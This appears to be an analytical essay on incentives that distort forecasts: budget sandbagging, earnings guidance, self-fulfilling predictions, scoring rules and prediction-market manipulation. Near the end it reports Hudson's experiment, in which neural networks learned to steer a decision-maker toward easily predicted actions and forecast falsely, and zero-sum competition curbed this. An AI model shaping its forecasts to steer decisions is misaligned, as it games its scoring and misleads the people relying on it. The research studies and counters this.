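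Superiors expect low estimates and push them up, so the final budget depends partly on who negotiates better. In one company's budget process, the chief executive gave division presidents who negotiated better a smaller share of the gap between forecasts and the overall target. Over five years, the only planned number the company hit was net income, which determined the bonuses. Revenues and expenses were each at least 10% off.

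A low forecast can do damage even if no one holds back work. A sales vice-president at a large beverage company greatly underpredicted demand in his region so that he could easily beat the figure, and he insisted that the estimate was accurate. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's core product during an important holiday season.

Once the budget is fixed, the manager's incentives depend on how her results compare with it. If she is just short of the bonus, she will try to bring sales forward. One maker of heavy equipment shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that it could book the sales in time, then finished assembling them there at great expense. If she has no chance of reaching the bonus, she gains by making a bad year worse, for example by taking next year's expenses now. If she is near the cap, she gains by delaying sales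 until next year. The same bonus plan can therefore inflate results in one year and suppress them in the next.

Jensen thinks the total cost is very large, but acknowledges that no good overall estimate exists. His best example comes from Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded how much he and the other lathe operators produced. Roy estimated that productivity would rise by 33% to 150% if workers stopped deliberately restricting output. From this, Jensen suggests possible gains of 50–100% in places with similar problems. Roy's records from one mid-twentieth-century shop can't support a figure for the whole economy, but they do suggest that holding back output can cost a firm far more than a poor forecast does.

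The person who sets a target may also want it low. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) studied sales managers at 244 firms who had their own quotas. When managers were close to meeting those quotas, they had a personal reason to keep poor performers and lower those employees' targets. Benson estimates that this incentive accounts for 13–15% of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers. Giving salespeople a reason to forecast honestly won't fix this, because the distortion comes from their manager.

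### Straight-line pay

Jensen proposes keeping budgets for planning but no longer using them to decide pay and promotion. If a manager earns $100 for every unit she sells, she gets $10,000 for selling 100 units whether her budget was 80 or 120. She has no financial reason to argue for a low budget, and none to move sales from one year to another except to be paid sooner.

Straight-line pay protects only against targets that affect pay. If her superiors respond to a good year by cutting the rate to $80 a unit, the ratchet effect returns. Straight-line pay also gives her no financial reason to forecast carefully, because she earns the same whatever she forecasts. In scoring-rule terms, it is proper but not strictly proper. The Soviet scheme and Gonik's were attempts to solve this problem for organizations that need a good forecast before production starts.

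Removing a target may not make people work less. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* compared target-based pay, straight piece rates and a tournament in a laboratory experiment in which participants made words from scrambled letters over seven rounds. It reports similar productivity under all three. Making words is very different from running a division, though, so the result may not apply there.

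Jensen also warns against bonuses that rise faster as performance improves. In his example, a manager earns $10,000 for reaching 80% of the budget, $12,000 for 100% and $20,000 for 120%. If she shifts a fifth of one year's results into the next, she averages $15,000 a year instead of $12,000, without selling anything more.

This weakness also affects proper scoring rules for the mean, because they are all built from a convex function. Under such a rule, a manager who forecasts 80 and then 120, and delivers both, earns more than one who forecasts and delivers 100 twice. The Soviet scheme avoids this because the bonus of a manager who knows exactly what he will make rises by the same β for every tonne. Shifting steel between years therefore gains him nothing unless the planners use his output to set later targets.

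### Guiding analysts to a figure the company can beat

Analysts at banks and brokers publish estimates of what a company will earn, and investors compare the result with those estimates. The company's managers have some control over earnings, and they also influence the estimates by giving analysts hints, known as guidance. They can therefore beat the estimates by raising earnings, by changing how they account for them, or by persuading analysts to expect less. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) cite research showing that guidance is more common than adjusting the accounts.

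If managers want to impress investors, they should care most about beating the forecast when they are about to sell shares. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) tested this in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, using a large set of US analyst forecasts from 1984 to 2001 and records of insider share sales and new share issues. Analysts usually started out too optimistic and lowered their estimates as the earnings announcement approached. In the 1980s, the final estimates were still slightly optimistic on average. By the mid-to-late 1990s, they had become pessimistic, so companies typically beat them.

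The pattern was stronger where insiders sold shares afterwards:

| | No net insider selling | Net insider selling after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the final forecast was too low | 54% | 66% |
| Chance that forecasts went from too high to too low | 21% | 27% |

Richardson and colleagues link the change in the 1990s to the growing use of stock options to pay executives, and to company rules that kept insiders from trading in the weeks before an announcement. By 1997, 80% of firms had such rules, so insiders increasingly sold shares just after the results came out, when a disappointment would cost them most.

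The study couldn't observe what managers told analysts or why. A strong quarter could explain both the insider sales and the low final forecast, because earnings could exceed the forecast and insiders might sell after the share price rose. Later research found more signs of downward guidance at firms that had only just met their forecasts than at firms that had just missed them, but no more when managers were selling shares. The evidence for a general walk-down is therefore stronger than the evidence that insider sales drive it. Even without insider selling, more than half of the final forecasts were too low, so share sales could explain only part of the pattern.

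Analysts have reasons to cooperate with managers. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please managers gave too much weight to the managers' guidance on short-term earnings, especially before share offerings that might bring work to the analysts' banks. Their forecasts became less accurate, but on average their banks won more of the business. Research described by Washington University in St. Louis found that analysts who keep an earnings forecast low may put the good news in the report's text or in a higher share price target. Their clients, who read the whole report, learn what the analysts think, while investors who see only the earnings forecast get a distorted picture.

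Investors could in principle allow for low forecasts, just as Soviet planners could allow for a target at the 25th percentile, but this wouldn't necessarily end the practice. Suppose everyone knows that companies usually beat the forecast by two cents a share. A company that gave honest guidance and then met the forecast exactly would look two cents a share worse than it was. Each company therefore has a reason to keep guiding analysts toward low forecasts even if no investor is fooled.

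Managers may sometimes want their company to miss analysts' estimates. A company that plans to buy back its own shares gains from a lower price, and Teoh and colleagues examine whether managers in this position guide analysts up to an estimate that the company will then miss. If so, managers' control over both the forecast and the result would lead to high estimates rather than low ones.

### When a high estimate pays

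People also give high estimates when they want approval or money. A factory manager might estimate 90 tonnes if the planners will use the figure as a target, but 120 if they will use it to decide which factory gets a new furnace.

If the planners use the same figure for both, the two motives partly offset each other. Suppose that each extra tonne in the manager's target brings him additional funding worth h to him. Raising the target by a tonne now earns β + h instead of β, and the chance of falling short at his best target becomes

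F = (β + h − α)/(γ − α).

With α, β and γ still at 1, 2 and 5, and output equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 tonnes, his estimate is 90 tonnes if h is 0, 100 if h is 1, and 110 if h is 2. Once h reaches 3, he gives the highest figure the planners will believe. The planners could bring the estimate back down from 110 to 90 by raising the penalty for a shortfall from 5 to 13 per tonne, but this works only if he expects to still be in the job when the penalty falls due.

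Scheele notes in *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* that sales departments' demand forecasts are often systematically too high, and gives incentive systems as one cause. A department that earns commission on sales but doesn't pay for unsold stock would rather have too much stock than too little. The beverage vice-president gave a low forecast because his bonus depended on beating it. A simple commission would have given him a reason to exaggerate demand instead. *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* adds a penalty for forecast errors to correct the problem. The researchers based the design on a model of how people actually behave, then tested it in an experiment with new conditions and new participants.

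Superiors can also demand high figures. Nina Aversano, who ran North American sales for the telecommunications company Lucent, claimed in a lawsuit that the company forced her to retire after she warned its chief executive that growth projections were too high. If her account is right, giving an honest forecast hurt her more than missing a target would have.

A contractor gains by stating a low cost while competing for a job, but may prefer a high estimate once he has the contract. Weitzman gives the example of a government that hires a firm to build an experimental nuclear reactor and wants to know early what it will cost. Suppose the firm must pay 40% of any cost above its estimate and may keep 20% of any saving below it. Raising the estimate by a dollar then earns the firm 40 cents if costs run over and 20 cents if they don't, so it will state the highest cost the government will accept.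 Weitzman suggests using the three-stage Soviet scheme here, rewarding lower costs instead of higher output.

The winning bid can be too low even when every bidder is honest. Suppose ten contractors make unbiased estimates of a project's cost, with independent errors that are typically about 10% of the true cost. The lowest estimate will on average be about 15% too low, so a client who always chooses the lowest bid will regularly see cost overruns.

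## Forecasts that change the outcome by being announced

In the examples so far, forecasters change the outcome by acting, as when the analyst works late or goes home, or the factory manager runs or stops his machines. But a forecast can also change the outcome just because someone hears it. If a newspaper says that a bank is likely to fail, its readers may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. If the analyst tells the office that she will probably finish on time, the colleagues who supply her figures may answer her requests first. A confident forecast on Monday may also encourage the analyst herself on Thursday. In some psychology experiments, merely asking people about an action changed how many of them took it.

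For performative forecasts like these, q is a function of the report, q = f(r). A forecast is self-fulfilling if f(r) = r, so q equals the report once people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is honest, because the forecaster announces what she expects to happen after her announcement.

### When a self-fulfilling forecast exists

A forecast r is self-fulfilling if the graph of f(r) against r meets the diagonal there. The curve can't be below the diagonal at r = 0 or above it at r = 1, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the same is true with any number of outcomes, and that there is only one self-fulfilling forecast if any change in the report moves q by at most some fixed fraction, below 1, of that change.

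When a forecast has a stronger influence on the outcome, several different forecasts can be self-fulfilling. In their example, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the more likely it says a run is, the more readers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. The newspaper would be equally honest publishing any of them, but the depositors would much prefer the 10% forecast.

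In some cases, no forecast is correct once it is announced. Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, gives an example that fits an epidemic. Officials impose restrictions if the forecast probability of many infections is above 0.5. The true probability is 0.25 with restrictions and 0.8 without them. A forecast above 0.5 is too high because it triggers restrictions, and a forecast of 0.5 or below is too low because it doesn't. Under the Brier loss, the forecaster does best to announce exactly 0.5, so officials do nothing even though the true probability is then 0.8.

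The sudden jump in the officials' response causes the problem. If their chance of imposing restrictions rose steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.4 to 1 at a forecast of 0.6, a forecast of about 0.51 would be self-fulfilling.

### Why the best report is not the honest one

Even when a self-fulfilling forecast exists, a proper scoring rule usually doesn't reward the forecaster for giving it. Chan uses a simple model in which the outcome drifts towards the forecast:

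q = a·r + (1 − a)·p.

Here p is the probability before anyone hears the forecast, and a is the forecast's influence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the analyst's chance of finishing is p = 0.6, and a = 0.2 because her colleagues help more when she sounds confident. Only a forecast of 0.6 will match her chance of finishing after she announces it.

Her expected Brier loss is still q(1 − q) + (r − q)². If she raises her report from 0.6 to 0.61, q rises to 0.602. The report is then off by 0.008, which adds 0.000064 to her expected loss, but the outcome is slightly more predictable, which subtracts about 0.0004. When the exaggeration is small, the increase in loss grows with its square and the reduction grows in proportion to it, so some exaggeration always lowers her expected loss.

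Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives her best report, for a below one half:

r = p + a(2p − 1)/(2 − 4a).

If the formula gives more than 1, she reports 1. Above one half, her best report is always either 0 or 1. The table shows her best report when p is 0.6.

| Influence (a) | Best report (r) | Resulting chance (q) | Error in the report | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.240 |
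| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.027 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

At a = 0.5 her expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1r, which falls as r rises. She therefore reports that she is certain to finish, even though she knows her chance is only 0.8. If p were below one half, she would understate her chances instead.

An analyst who can choose her effort freely has no reason to accept this inaccuracy. If she wants a 0.8 chance of finishing, she can work hard enough to get one and then report 0.8. Oka and colleagues' proof that a worker's best forecast matches her conduct depends on her being able to correct the forecast without changing her conduct. She can't do that when the announcement moves q. Correcting her report from 1 to 0.8 lowers her chance to 0.7, and correcting it again to 0.7 lowers her chance to 0.65.

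The bank run is a more worrying case. Under the Brier loss, the newspaper's expected loss is 0.09 if it forecasts a 10% or 90% chance of a run, and 0.24 if it forecasts 60%. Announcing that a run is certain raises the probability of one to about 95% and reduces the newspaper's expected loss to 0.054.

Switching to another scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only self-fulfilling forecast isn't the best one. They also show that these cases are typical. If f is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth range of possibilities, a best report between 0 and 1 is almost never self-fulfilling.

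### How wrong the report can be

For the Brier loss, whenever the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, its error is

r − q = f′(r)·(r − ½),

where f′(r) is the slope of f, or how far q moves for a small change in the report. At the extremes, the error can't be larger than this formula gives. A forecast whose influence is never above 0.1 can therefore be wrong by at most 0.05. That may be tolerable for a sales forecast, though not for a forecast of whether a reactor will fail.

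Oesterheld and colleagues derive a similar limit for any smooth proper scoring rule. Each such rule has a convex curve of expected scores. The forecaster gains more by shifting q where the curve is steeper, and loses more by misreporting where its curvature is greater. Her error is at most the forecast's influence times the steepness divided by the curvature.

With two outcomes, a designer can make this ratio as small as he likes by choosing an exponential curve, e^(Kr), which makes the ratio 1/K everywhere. With K = 20 and an influence of 0.2, the analyst would report 0.6125 and the true chance would be 0.6025, an error of only 0.01.

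However, the rule then penalizes her about nine million times as much for a small misreport near 0.9 as for the same misreport near 0.1. If the firm charged her a cent for the misreport near 0.1, it would have to charge her about $89,000 for the one near 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has a version of this defect, which gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks. A firm therefore seems very unlikely to use such a rule.

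This solution does not work with three or more outcomes. If a project can finish on time, finish late or be canceled, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given degree of influence. When the influence is small, the best possible guarantee allows an error at least proportional to the influence.

To estimate the typical size of errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score, with the forecast's influence drawn at random. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. For example, a forecaster would be off by that much after putting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. The strength of the influence was a rather poor predictor of the error, and the location of the self-fulfilling forecast mattered more. Because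 the researchers invented the influences, the simulations can't be used to estimate how inaccurate real announcements are, but they do show that the problem isn't confined to a few contrived cases.

### Audits, repetition and scoring only the error

Chan's model also includes audits. Suppose the principal sometimes investigates the analyst and fines her if she misreported, so that her expected fine is m/2 times (r − p)². Her best report is then

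r = p + a(2p − 1)/(m + 2 − 4a).

With an influence of 0.2, the forecast falls from 0.633 with no fine to 0.6125 at m = 2 and 0.604 at m = 10. It never reaches 0.6, because the fine for a very small exaggeration is smaller than the gain from it. Chan therefore suggests replacing the score with a fixed salary, so that the forecaster's only incentive is to avoid the fine.

This works in the model only if the auditor knows p at least roughly, and a principal who knew p would hardly need the forecast. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true figure, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

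Another difficulty is that p isn't always the right answer. Chan also considers forecasts that pull the outcome towards even odds, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because everyone says she will win. In that version of the model, if her chance is 0.8 before the forecast, publishing 0.8 lowers it to 0.69. A forecast of about 0.73 would be self-fulfilling. Without an audit, the forecaster would say 0.68 and the true chance would be 0.76. An audit that forced the forecaster to say 0.8 would therefore increase the error from 0.08 to 0.11.

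Honest forecasts are easier to get from a forecaster who ignores her own influence. If she treats the last observed q as fixed and reports it each time, then at a = 0.5 her reports go from 1 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and eventually 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several standard learning methods end at or near a self-fulfilling forecast in this way. But which one they reach can depend on where they start. In the bank example, repeated forecasts drift down to 10% if they start just below 60% and up to 90% if they start just above it. In the epidemic example, repeated forecasts alternate between 0.8 and 0.25 forever. A person paid by her score may also notice her influence and start to use it.

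Boeken and colleagues propose a different payment. All the trouble comes from the term q(1 − q), which rewards predictable outcomes, so they would charge the forecaster only for the error, (r − q)². The principal doesn't know q, but he can estimate it if the same forecast covers several independent cases. If the event happens in a share s of n cases, he charges

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the gap that comes from chance. If the forecaster says 0.7 and there are six successes in ten, the charge is about −0.017, so she receives a small payment. Over many such batches, a forecaster pays zero on average if her report is self-fulfilling and more than zero otherwise.

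The method needs at least two comparable cases, which rules out the analyst's single deadline. It also treats all self-fulfilling forecasts alike, so it would give the newspaper no reason to forecast a 10% chance of a bank run rather than a 90% chance. Finally, the cases must be independent. An analyst who rates ten tasks at 70% and stops after the seventh success gets a success share of exactly 0.7 and a charge of −0.023. Honest forecasts average a charge of zero, so stopping early earns her money as well as making her look calibrated.

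### Forecasts that steer a decision

An announced forecast often changes the outcome because somebody uses it to make a decision. *Joint Scoring Rules*, a paper by Rubi Hudson, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for these patients is correct, because a forecast above 70% lowers their risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The forecaster minimizes its expected Brier loss by reporting exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and most of them die.

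A natural remedy is to ask for a *conditional forecast*, with one figure for each action. The forecaster should say 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and both figures are correct whatever the hospital then does. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things can influence which, the announcement must affect the outcome solely through the action for us to be sure that a correct forecast exists. If nurses who hear "90%" also give the patient less attention, the correct figure without extra care again depends on the forecast.

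The actions also have to be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish, so the forecast can still influence what the diner orders. Listing every possible action in detail could make the list very long, but if the incentives for honesty hold, the decision maker can repeatedly split it in two and ask which half leads to a better result. This takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

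But conditional forecasts create a new reason to lie. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital gives the extra care and her expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If she says that extra care would raise the chance of dying to 95%, the hospital withholds it. She is then scored on her forecast for patients without extra care, which is an honest 90%, and her expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody finds out that the 95% was false, because no patient of this type gets the extra care.

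Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable for a single forecaster when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best and the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike regardless of which ones he prefers. No such rule can guarantee both that he takes the best action and that the forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about it. In their example, the forecaster steers the decision maker from an option with a 50% chance of success to one with a 25% chance, because the second is easier to predict.

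Boeken and colleagues show that the forecaster may give a false forecast even for the action that the decision maker takes. In their version of the example, honest forecasts of 0.5 for the first action and 0.25 for the second lead the decision maker to take the first, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If she forecasts 0.4 for both, the decision maker takes the second, and her expected loss falls to 0.21 even though the true figure for that action is 0.25.

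According to Hudson, Chen, Kash and colleagues found in 2011 that the decision maker can remove the incentive by choosing at random. The decision maker gives every action some chance and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the action taken. If the hospital gives extra care 99% of the time, the forecaster expects to lose 0.99 × 0.16/0.99 from the patients who get it and 0.01 × 0.09/0.01 from those who don't. The total is 0.25 whatever the percentages are, so she gains nothing by steering the hospital's choice. But the hospital has to withhold a lifesaving treatment from one patient in a hundred and know the exact percentages.

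Oesterheld and Conitzer's decision scoring rules (2020) pay the forecaster in proportion to how well the decision turns out. If the hospital pays her 1 for each patient who survives, she expects 0.8 per patient if it gives the care and 0.1 if it doesn't, so she wants it to make the right choice. But she has no reason to get the figures right, because forecasting a 60% chance of death without care and a 50% chance with it would lead to the same choice and earn her the same amount.

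Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a proper score whose weight is less than the difference in expected value between any two actions, which is 0.7 here. With a weight of 0.5 on 1 minus the Brier loss, an honest forecaster expects 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 1.22, while one who persuades the hospital not to give the care expects 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.555.

This rule also works if the forecaster can affect the patient's survival directly. Survival earns her 1, which is more than the accuracy weight of 0.5, so the rule meets the condition for never rewarding failure. But the principal has to value every outcome in advance. This is easy if he cares only about survival, and harder if he also cares about pain, disability and cost. Hudson adds that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or his ability to report it.

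### When the forecaster has a favorite decision

A forecaster may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to her score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, depending on the chance of rain. The weather forecaster has a connection to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor uses the hall.

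Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.4, the forecaster believes it is 0.35, and the kickback is worth 0.1 units of Brier loss to her. Saying 0.4 raises her expected Brier loss by only (0.4 − 0.35)² = 0.0025, so she says 0.4. Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*, a payment that offsets her interest in the decision. If the mayor pays her 0.1 less whenever he books the hall, she gains nothing from the booking, and her best forecast is again what she believes. More generally, Boutilier proves that the payment and her private benefit must add up to a proper scoring rule.

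The mayor therefore has to know how large the kickback is, but a small mistake does limited harm. If the kickback is worth 0.11 and he compensates for only 0.10, she will exaggerate only if her belief is within 0.1 of the threshold, since a larger misreport would lower her expected score by more than the remaining 0.01. Near the threshold, the mayor also loses little by choosing wrongly. Boutilier suggests designing a score that penalizes misreports especially heavily there.

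This remedy doesn't cover a forecaster who can change the outcome. In Boutilier's example, the forecaster can influence where the ceremony takes place but not whether it rains.

### Forecasters who compete with each other

Hudson's own solution uses at least two forecasters. Each receives her score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. If the hospital chooses the more predictable action, all the forecasters score better, and the improvement cancels out. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by steering the decision, but she still gains by being more accurate than the others.

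Suppose two forecasters both tell the hospital that extra care would raise the chance of dying to 95%. The hospital withholds the care, both forecasters get the same score, and neither gains anything. Now suppose one of them instead reports the true chance, 20%. In Hudson's main version, the hospital judges each action by the most favorable forecast anyone gives for it, so it gives the care. The honest forecaster then beats the other by (0.95 − 0.2)² = 0.5625. The shared lie isn't stable, because either forecaster could gain by telling the truth.

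Hudson proves that with this payment, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing her report, the hospital takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth. The forecasts for that action are also honest. Forecasts for actions it doesn't take may still be wrong. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum competition of this kind can produce these incentives.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, the incentive to steer can return. Suppose the second forecaster knows nothing and says 50% for everything, which always gives her a Brier loss of 0.25. The informed forecaster's expected advantage is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 if the hospital gives the care and 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 if it doesn't, so she does better if the hospital withholds the care. If the hospital averages the two forecasts, she can make it do so by saying 90% without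 care and 95% with it. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work.

To test the idea, Hudson trained small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting them learn from how their forecasts affected the decision. Networks scored alone became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, because they steered the decision towards predictable actions. With these networks, the decision maker's results stopped improving early. When networks competed for a zero-sum score, their forecasts became more accurate across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

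In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced the steering faster than removing the reward for it. Using one network for both forecasts comes close to meeting the assumption of shared knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about rival experts who each know something the other doesn't.

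Competition also gives the wrong incentive to forecasters who can change the outcome directly. Suppose two engineers both know that a product has a 90% chance of launching on time, and one of them can secretly delay it. If she reports 10% while her rival reports 90%, and she then causes the delay, her Brier loss is 0.01 and her rival's is 0.81, so the sabotage puts her 0.80 ahead. Hudson's theorem doesn't cover her, since it applies only to forecasters who influence the outcome through their predictions.

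## Betting on an event one can bring about

An engineer who secretly delays a launch gains because her rival expected the launch to go well. A trader in a prediction market can profit from other people's wrong forecasts in the same way.

A prediction market sells contracts that usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a late launch costs 10 cents, traders as a group put the chance of a delay at roughly 10%. Suppose the engineer has $100 to spend. She could buy 1,000 of these contracts, delay the launch and collect $1,000, a profit of $900. If she instead bought the opposite contract at 90 cents and made sure the launch was on time, she would make only about $11.

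A trader who controls an outcome profits from the gap between a contract's price and what it will pay, so she has a reason to produce an outcome the market considers unlikely. She can multiply that profit by buying more contracts. A forecaster scored by Brier loss has no such reason to prefer a surprise. An analyst who predicts her own failure with certainty and then does no work has a loss of zero, whether or not others expected her to fail.

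The engineer's profit from betting on a delay still has to exceed whatever she would lose by causing it. Suppose she can finish on time and would get a $500 bonus for it. If contracts that pay $1 for a late finish sell for 10 cents, she needs at least 556 of them before a deliberate delay earns her more than the bonus. At 50 cents, she needs more than 1,000. In a small market she may not find that many at those prices, because her own purchases push the price up.

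An engineer who honestly expects a delay can also end up with a reason to cause one. Suppose she buys 520 contracts because she thinks the launch will be late, and then the work goes well. She has already spent the money, so she would now receive $520 if the launch is delayed and $500 if it is on time.

### Causing the event, knowing about it and moving the price

Researchers call it *outcome manipulation* when a trader changes the event to win a bet. Trading on inside information is different because the trader knows something about the outcome but doesn't control it. For example, a tester who has seen a product fail its final checks may buy contracts on a late launch before anyone else hears the news, but the launch would have been late anyway.

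A trader can also try to change the price rather than the event. A project leader might buy contracts on a punctual launch so that the directors see a high price and keep funding her team. She may think this worthwhile even if she loses money on the contracts. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) describe the same motive in election markets, where a high price can sustain donations and supporters' morale. The more the public trusts the market, the more a rich partisan gains by distorting it. A model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts that such distortions can last, partly because other traders learn from the false price.

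Traders who can influence an outcome often also have inside information about it. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) gives the example of a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about how a vote will go and can also influence it. Chakraborty and Das point out that traders sometimes have better information because they have power over the outcome.

### Two traders who decide the outcome

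Chakraborty and Das model a market in which two people trade on an outcome and then decide it themselves. Suppose Alice and Bob sit on a panel that will vote on a proposal. Each has a private opinion of it, good or bad. A contract pays 1 if both vote for the proposal, 0.5 if they split and 0 if both vote against it.

The price starts at 0.5. Alice trades first and can move it to any value. Bob may then get a chance to trade, with a probability Alice knows. He votes for what he believes unless he trades, in which case he votes for whatever earns him the most, as Alice always does. In the quadratic version of the market, each trader earns the squared error of the price before their trade minus the squared error of the price after it.

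Once Alice has raised the price above 0.5, a higher outcome always earns her more, so she will vote in favor. Bob can infer this from the price. Suppose she has moved it to 0.7. If he also votes in favor, the outcome will be 1, so he can move the price to 1 and earn (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If he votes against, the outcome will be 0.5, and moving the price there earns him (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. He therefore votes in favor. If Alice had moved the price to 0.8, the two amounts would be 0.04 and 0.09, and he would vote against. Both votes earn him the same amount at 0.75, halfway between the two outcomes he can produce. Like the engineer, Bob chooses whichever outcome is further from the price, regardless of his opinion of the proposal.

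If Alice is sure that Bob will trade, she moves the price to 0.75, which leaves him just enough profit to make agreeing with her worthwhile. He then moves it to 1, and both vote in favor. She earns 0.1875 and he earns 0.0625, so her share of the profit is 75%, compared with about 68% under the logarithmic rule.

If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice does better by forecasting his honest vote. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that he likes the proposal. If he certainly won't trade, her best price is the expected outcome, (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875. But if he does trade and the price is that high, he will vote against the proposal. The table shows how she weighs the two plans.

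| Chance that Bob trades | Her best honest price | Expected profit from honest price | Expected profit from moving the price to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.875 | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| 3% | 0.864 | 0.132 | 0.127 |
| 10% | 0.838 | 0.114 | 0.131 |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.090 | 0.138 |

She stops forecasting and starts coordinating once Bob's chance of trading rises above about 4.6%, so the market in this example works as intended only if he is very unlikely to trade. In two examples that Chakraborty and Das give for the logarithmic rule, the switch comes at about 17% and 4%.

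When Alice forecasts honestly, her price is the expected outcome, and others can usually infer her opinion from it. When she coordinates, she always sets the price at 0.75 or 0.25, which shows only whether she thinks Bob is more likely to approve or disapprove. Her vote may still match her opinion, but if Bob trades, his vote follows hers.

If Bob trades, the final price always equals the outcome. The market would look perfect to anyone who compared final prices with outcomes, even when the votes provided little information about the proposal.

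The model takes Bob's chance of trading as given, but he could earn 0.0625 by turning up to coordinate, so he would want to trade if he understood the game. On the other hand, neither trader in the model cares about the proposal itself, while real panel members usually do.

### Students who bet on their own ratings

Chakraborty, Das and colleagues put students in much the same position in a field experiment, reported in *Instructor Rating Markets* (2013). They ran markets on ten classes at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the fall of 2010, and anyone at the institute could trade. About every two weeks, students in each class rated their instructor, and each contract paid the average rating on a scale from 0 to 100.

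Some classes had only three to five raters, so one student's rating could change the payout substantially. In a class with five raters, a student who held 100 contracts and gave a rating of 100 instead of 0 would raise her payout by 2,000 units of the market's virtual currency. Students began each period with 50,000 units, and the most successful traders could win cash prizes of up to $150 in a raffle.

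Average prices over four days explained 58% of the variation in the coming ratings, while the previous ratings explained 48%. Most of the new information in the prices came from students in the class. When the price lay between the last rating and the next one, their trades moved it toward the next rating 53.5% of the time, while outsiders' trades did so 47.7% of the time.

Chakraborty and colleagues found little manipulation. In the seven classes where they could check, the market ratings correlated strongly (0.86) with the university's official evaluations, which suggests that most students rated honestly. In one apparent case of collusion, three students sold contracts on a course, rated it badly and together made about 9,000 units. They controlled 20% of the rating, which was the lowest that course received.

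Even that case is uncertain, because three students who sincerely disliked the course would also have sold its contracts and rated it badly. The experiment shows that people who can control an outcome don't always exploit that power when the prizes are small and they have some reason to be honest. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that students may have cared more about giving accurate feedback, or may not have noticed the opportunity.

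### Paying voters to be honest

On some decentralized platforms, users act as arbiters who vote on how a contract should pay out, and they may hold contracts themselves. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, propose a way to keep arbiters honest. A contract worth up to $1 pays out in proportion to the share of arbiters who report that the event happened, so one arbiter out of ten can change the payout by only 10 cents. Each arbiter also earns a payment, funded by trading fees, for agreeing with another arbiter chosen at random.

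Suppose an arbiter saw that the event happened, but holds 100 contracts that pay if it didn't. Lying would earn her $10 on the contracts. If the facts are clear, she might expect another arbiter to agree with an honest report 90% of the time and with a lie 10% of the time. Honesty is then more profitable on average if she is paid more than $12.50 for agreeing with the other arbiter. If the question is open to interpretation and these chances are 60% and 40%, the payment must exceed $50.

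The scheme needs a limit on how much an arbiter can bet, because a large enough holding would outweigh any fixed payment. Freeman and colleagues also suggest assigning arbiters only after trading closes, so that nobody knows in advance which market they could influence. These measures would not stop a trader who can change the event itself.

### Markets inside companies

When a company runs a prediction market on its own project, many employees can each help or hinder the project a little. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. Traders start with different views of its chances. Optimists bet on success and then work to help the project, while pessimists bet on failure and work to hold it back. Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted.

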